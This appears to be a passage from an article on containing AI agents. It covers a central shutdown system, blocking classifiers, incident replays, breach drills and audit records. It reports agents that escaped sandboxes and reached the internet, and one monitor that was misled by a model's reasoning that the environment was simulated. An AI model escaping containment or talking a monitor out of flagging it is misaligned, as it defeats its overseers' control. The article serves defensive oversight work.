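OpenAI's automatic shutdown had presumably looked reliable until September, when it was needed and failed. Its replacement, described in OpenAI's *Control Room*, is a central system that connects to every research job producing model output and stops that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It works through the servers that run the models, so it doesn't depend on researchers remembering to write a stop function. The delay occurs because stored permission checks take time to expire, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero.

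If Control Room goes down, model output stops too. This is the right default for a barrier, because an agent that disabled the system would also stop itself. But an ordinary fault could also interrupt a lot of research.

The 35 seconds are counted from the decision, not from the breach. In the September case, a person acknowledged the alert up to 18 minutes after the agent first got out. Even if that person had used Control Room immediately, the agent could still have been outside for almost 19 minutes, nearly all of it before anyone knew. OpenAI now stops a job automatically when a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, so no one has to respond to an alert first, but the agent can still act until the monitor detects it.

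Halting an agent can limit an attack that takes hours, but it can't protect a password, which the agent can send in well under a second. A check that protects secrets has to run before the action. In its August account, Anthropic describes a classifier for its evaluations that detects when a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier then blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

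Developers can test monitors by replaying old incidents. When Anthropic did this, its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour, and auto mode's classifier would have blocked two of the three main incidents. A separate monitor that reads models' reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. Replays take little effort, but a monitor tuned to past incidents will do well on them and may still miss a new kind.

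A developer can test the whole chain by staging a harmless breach without warning the staff on duty. A program in the sandbox contacts a server the developer controls, and the developer records when the alert arrives, when a person responds and when the model's output stops. A drill before September might well have exposed the faulty shutdown.

### The record an auditor should ask for

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. Its long-term aim is a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind that the aviation and nuclear industries use. For an information barrier, the documentation should let an outsider repeat the tests or see exactly where they fell short. An auditor should ask for:

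- the policy, stating what is secret, from whom, for how long, and what may cross
- the full configuration of the sandbox, with the dated result of the check for open routes before each run
- the exact model, tools, credentials, longest run and largest group of agents in the tests, and every change since then
- the list of markers, where the tester planted them and searched for them, and proof that the search could find one
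- every swap test, including abandoned ones, with the number of runs and the number of observers tried
- the number of clean trials and of distinct tasks, with the upper bound that follows from each
- the amount of effort that went into attacking the barrier, every gap found, and how many deliberately planted gaps the attackers missed
- the times from the latest drill, measured from the breach to the stop
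- past incidents and near misses, with the original explanation and any later correction

The auditor also needs to know how many transcripts exist and how many have been searched. Anthropic used an AI agent to select the 141,006 runs for its first review, and the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. The company found the fourth incident only in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, which it had asked to investigate. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for public internet addresses picked out 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed without finding another case of similar severity. An auditor should get the total number of runs from an independent source, such as billing records, and compare it with the number searched.

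Giving an auditor access provides stronger evidence than records the company selects. Anthropic's agreement with METR runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with the investigators. An auditor with this kind of access can choose which runs to examine and repeat a swap test with secrets the company has never seen.
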